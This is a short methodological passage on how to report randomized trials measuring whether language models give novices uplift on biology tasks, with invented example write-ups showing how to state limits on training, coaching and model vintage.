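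The trial could have missed a real benefit even for these participants, so it doesn't show that the models provide no uplift. Hong and colleagues are mostly careful about this, and warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. But they also present their pooled analysis as ruling out effects above about 2.6 times, and offer that limit as a basis for policy discussions. The limit applies only to people with similar preparation using models from mid-2025.

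A small result might come from an invented trial with several hundred people in each arm:

> All participants took two days of training before random assignment, and 90% passed a practical check of AI use. Participants with AI succeeded 6 percentage points more often than those without it (95% confidence interval 1 to 11). The trial did not test people with more or less training.

Researchers should not add that the model is therefore safe, because a six-point gain may be too large if the harm is severe enough, and a more skilled actor might gain more.

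For a large result, Zhang and colleagues could write the following, if they did not in fact give participants a tutorial:

In one trial, novices were about 17% accurate with AI and 5% without it on biology questions and computer-based tasks. The trial did not include laboratory work. The novices received no training in using the models, but some had experience in prompt engineering. The gain might be larger for people with more preparation and smaller for people new to AI.

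They go further in their discussion, writing that people with limited experience can now do tasks that once took years of formal training, including designing experiments and troubleshooting protocols. The trial supports this for written and computer-based versions of such tasks. It doesn't show how much of the benefit would remain for novices who had never worked with language models.

If staff coached participants, the conclusion should say "with AI and advice from staff" instead of "with AI".
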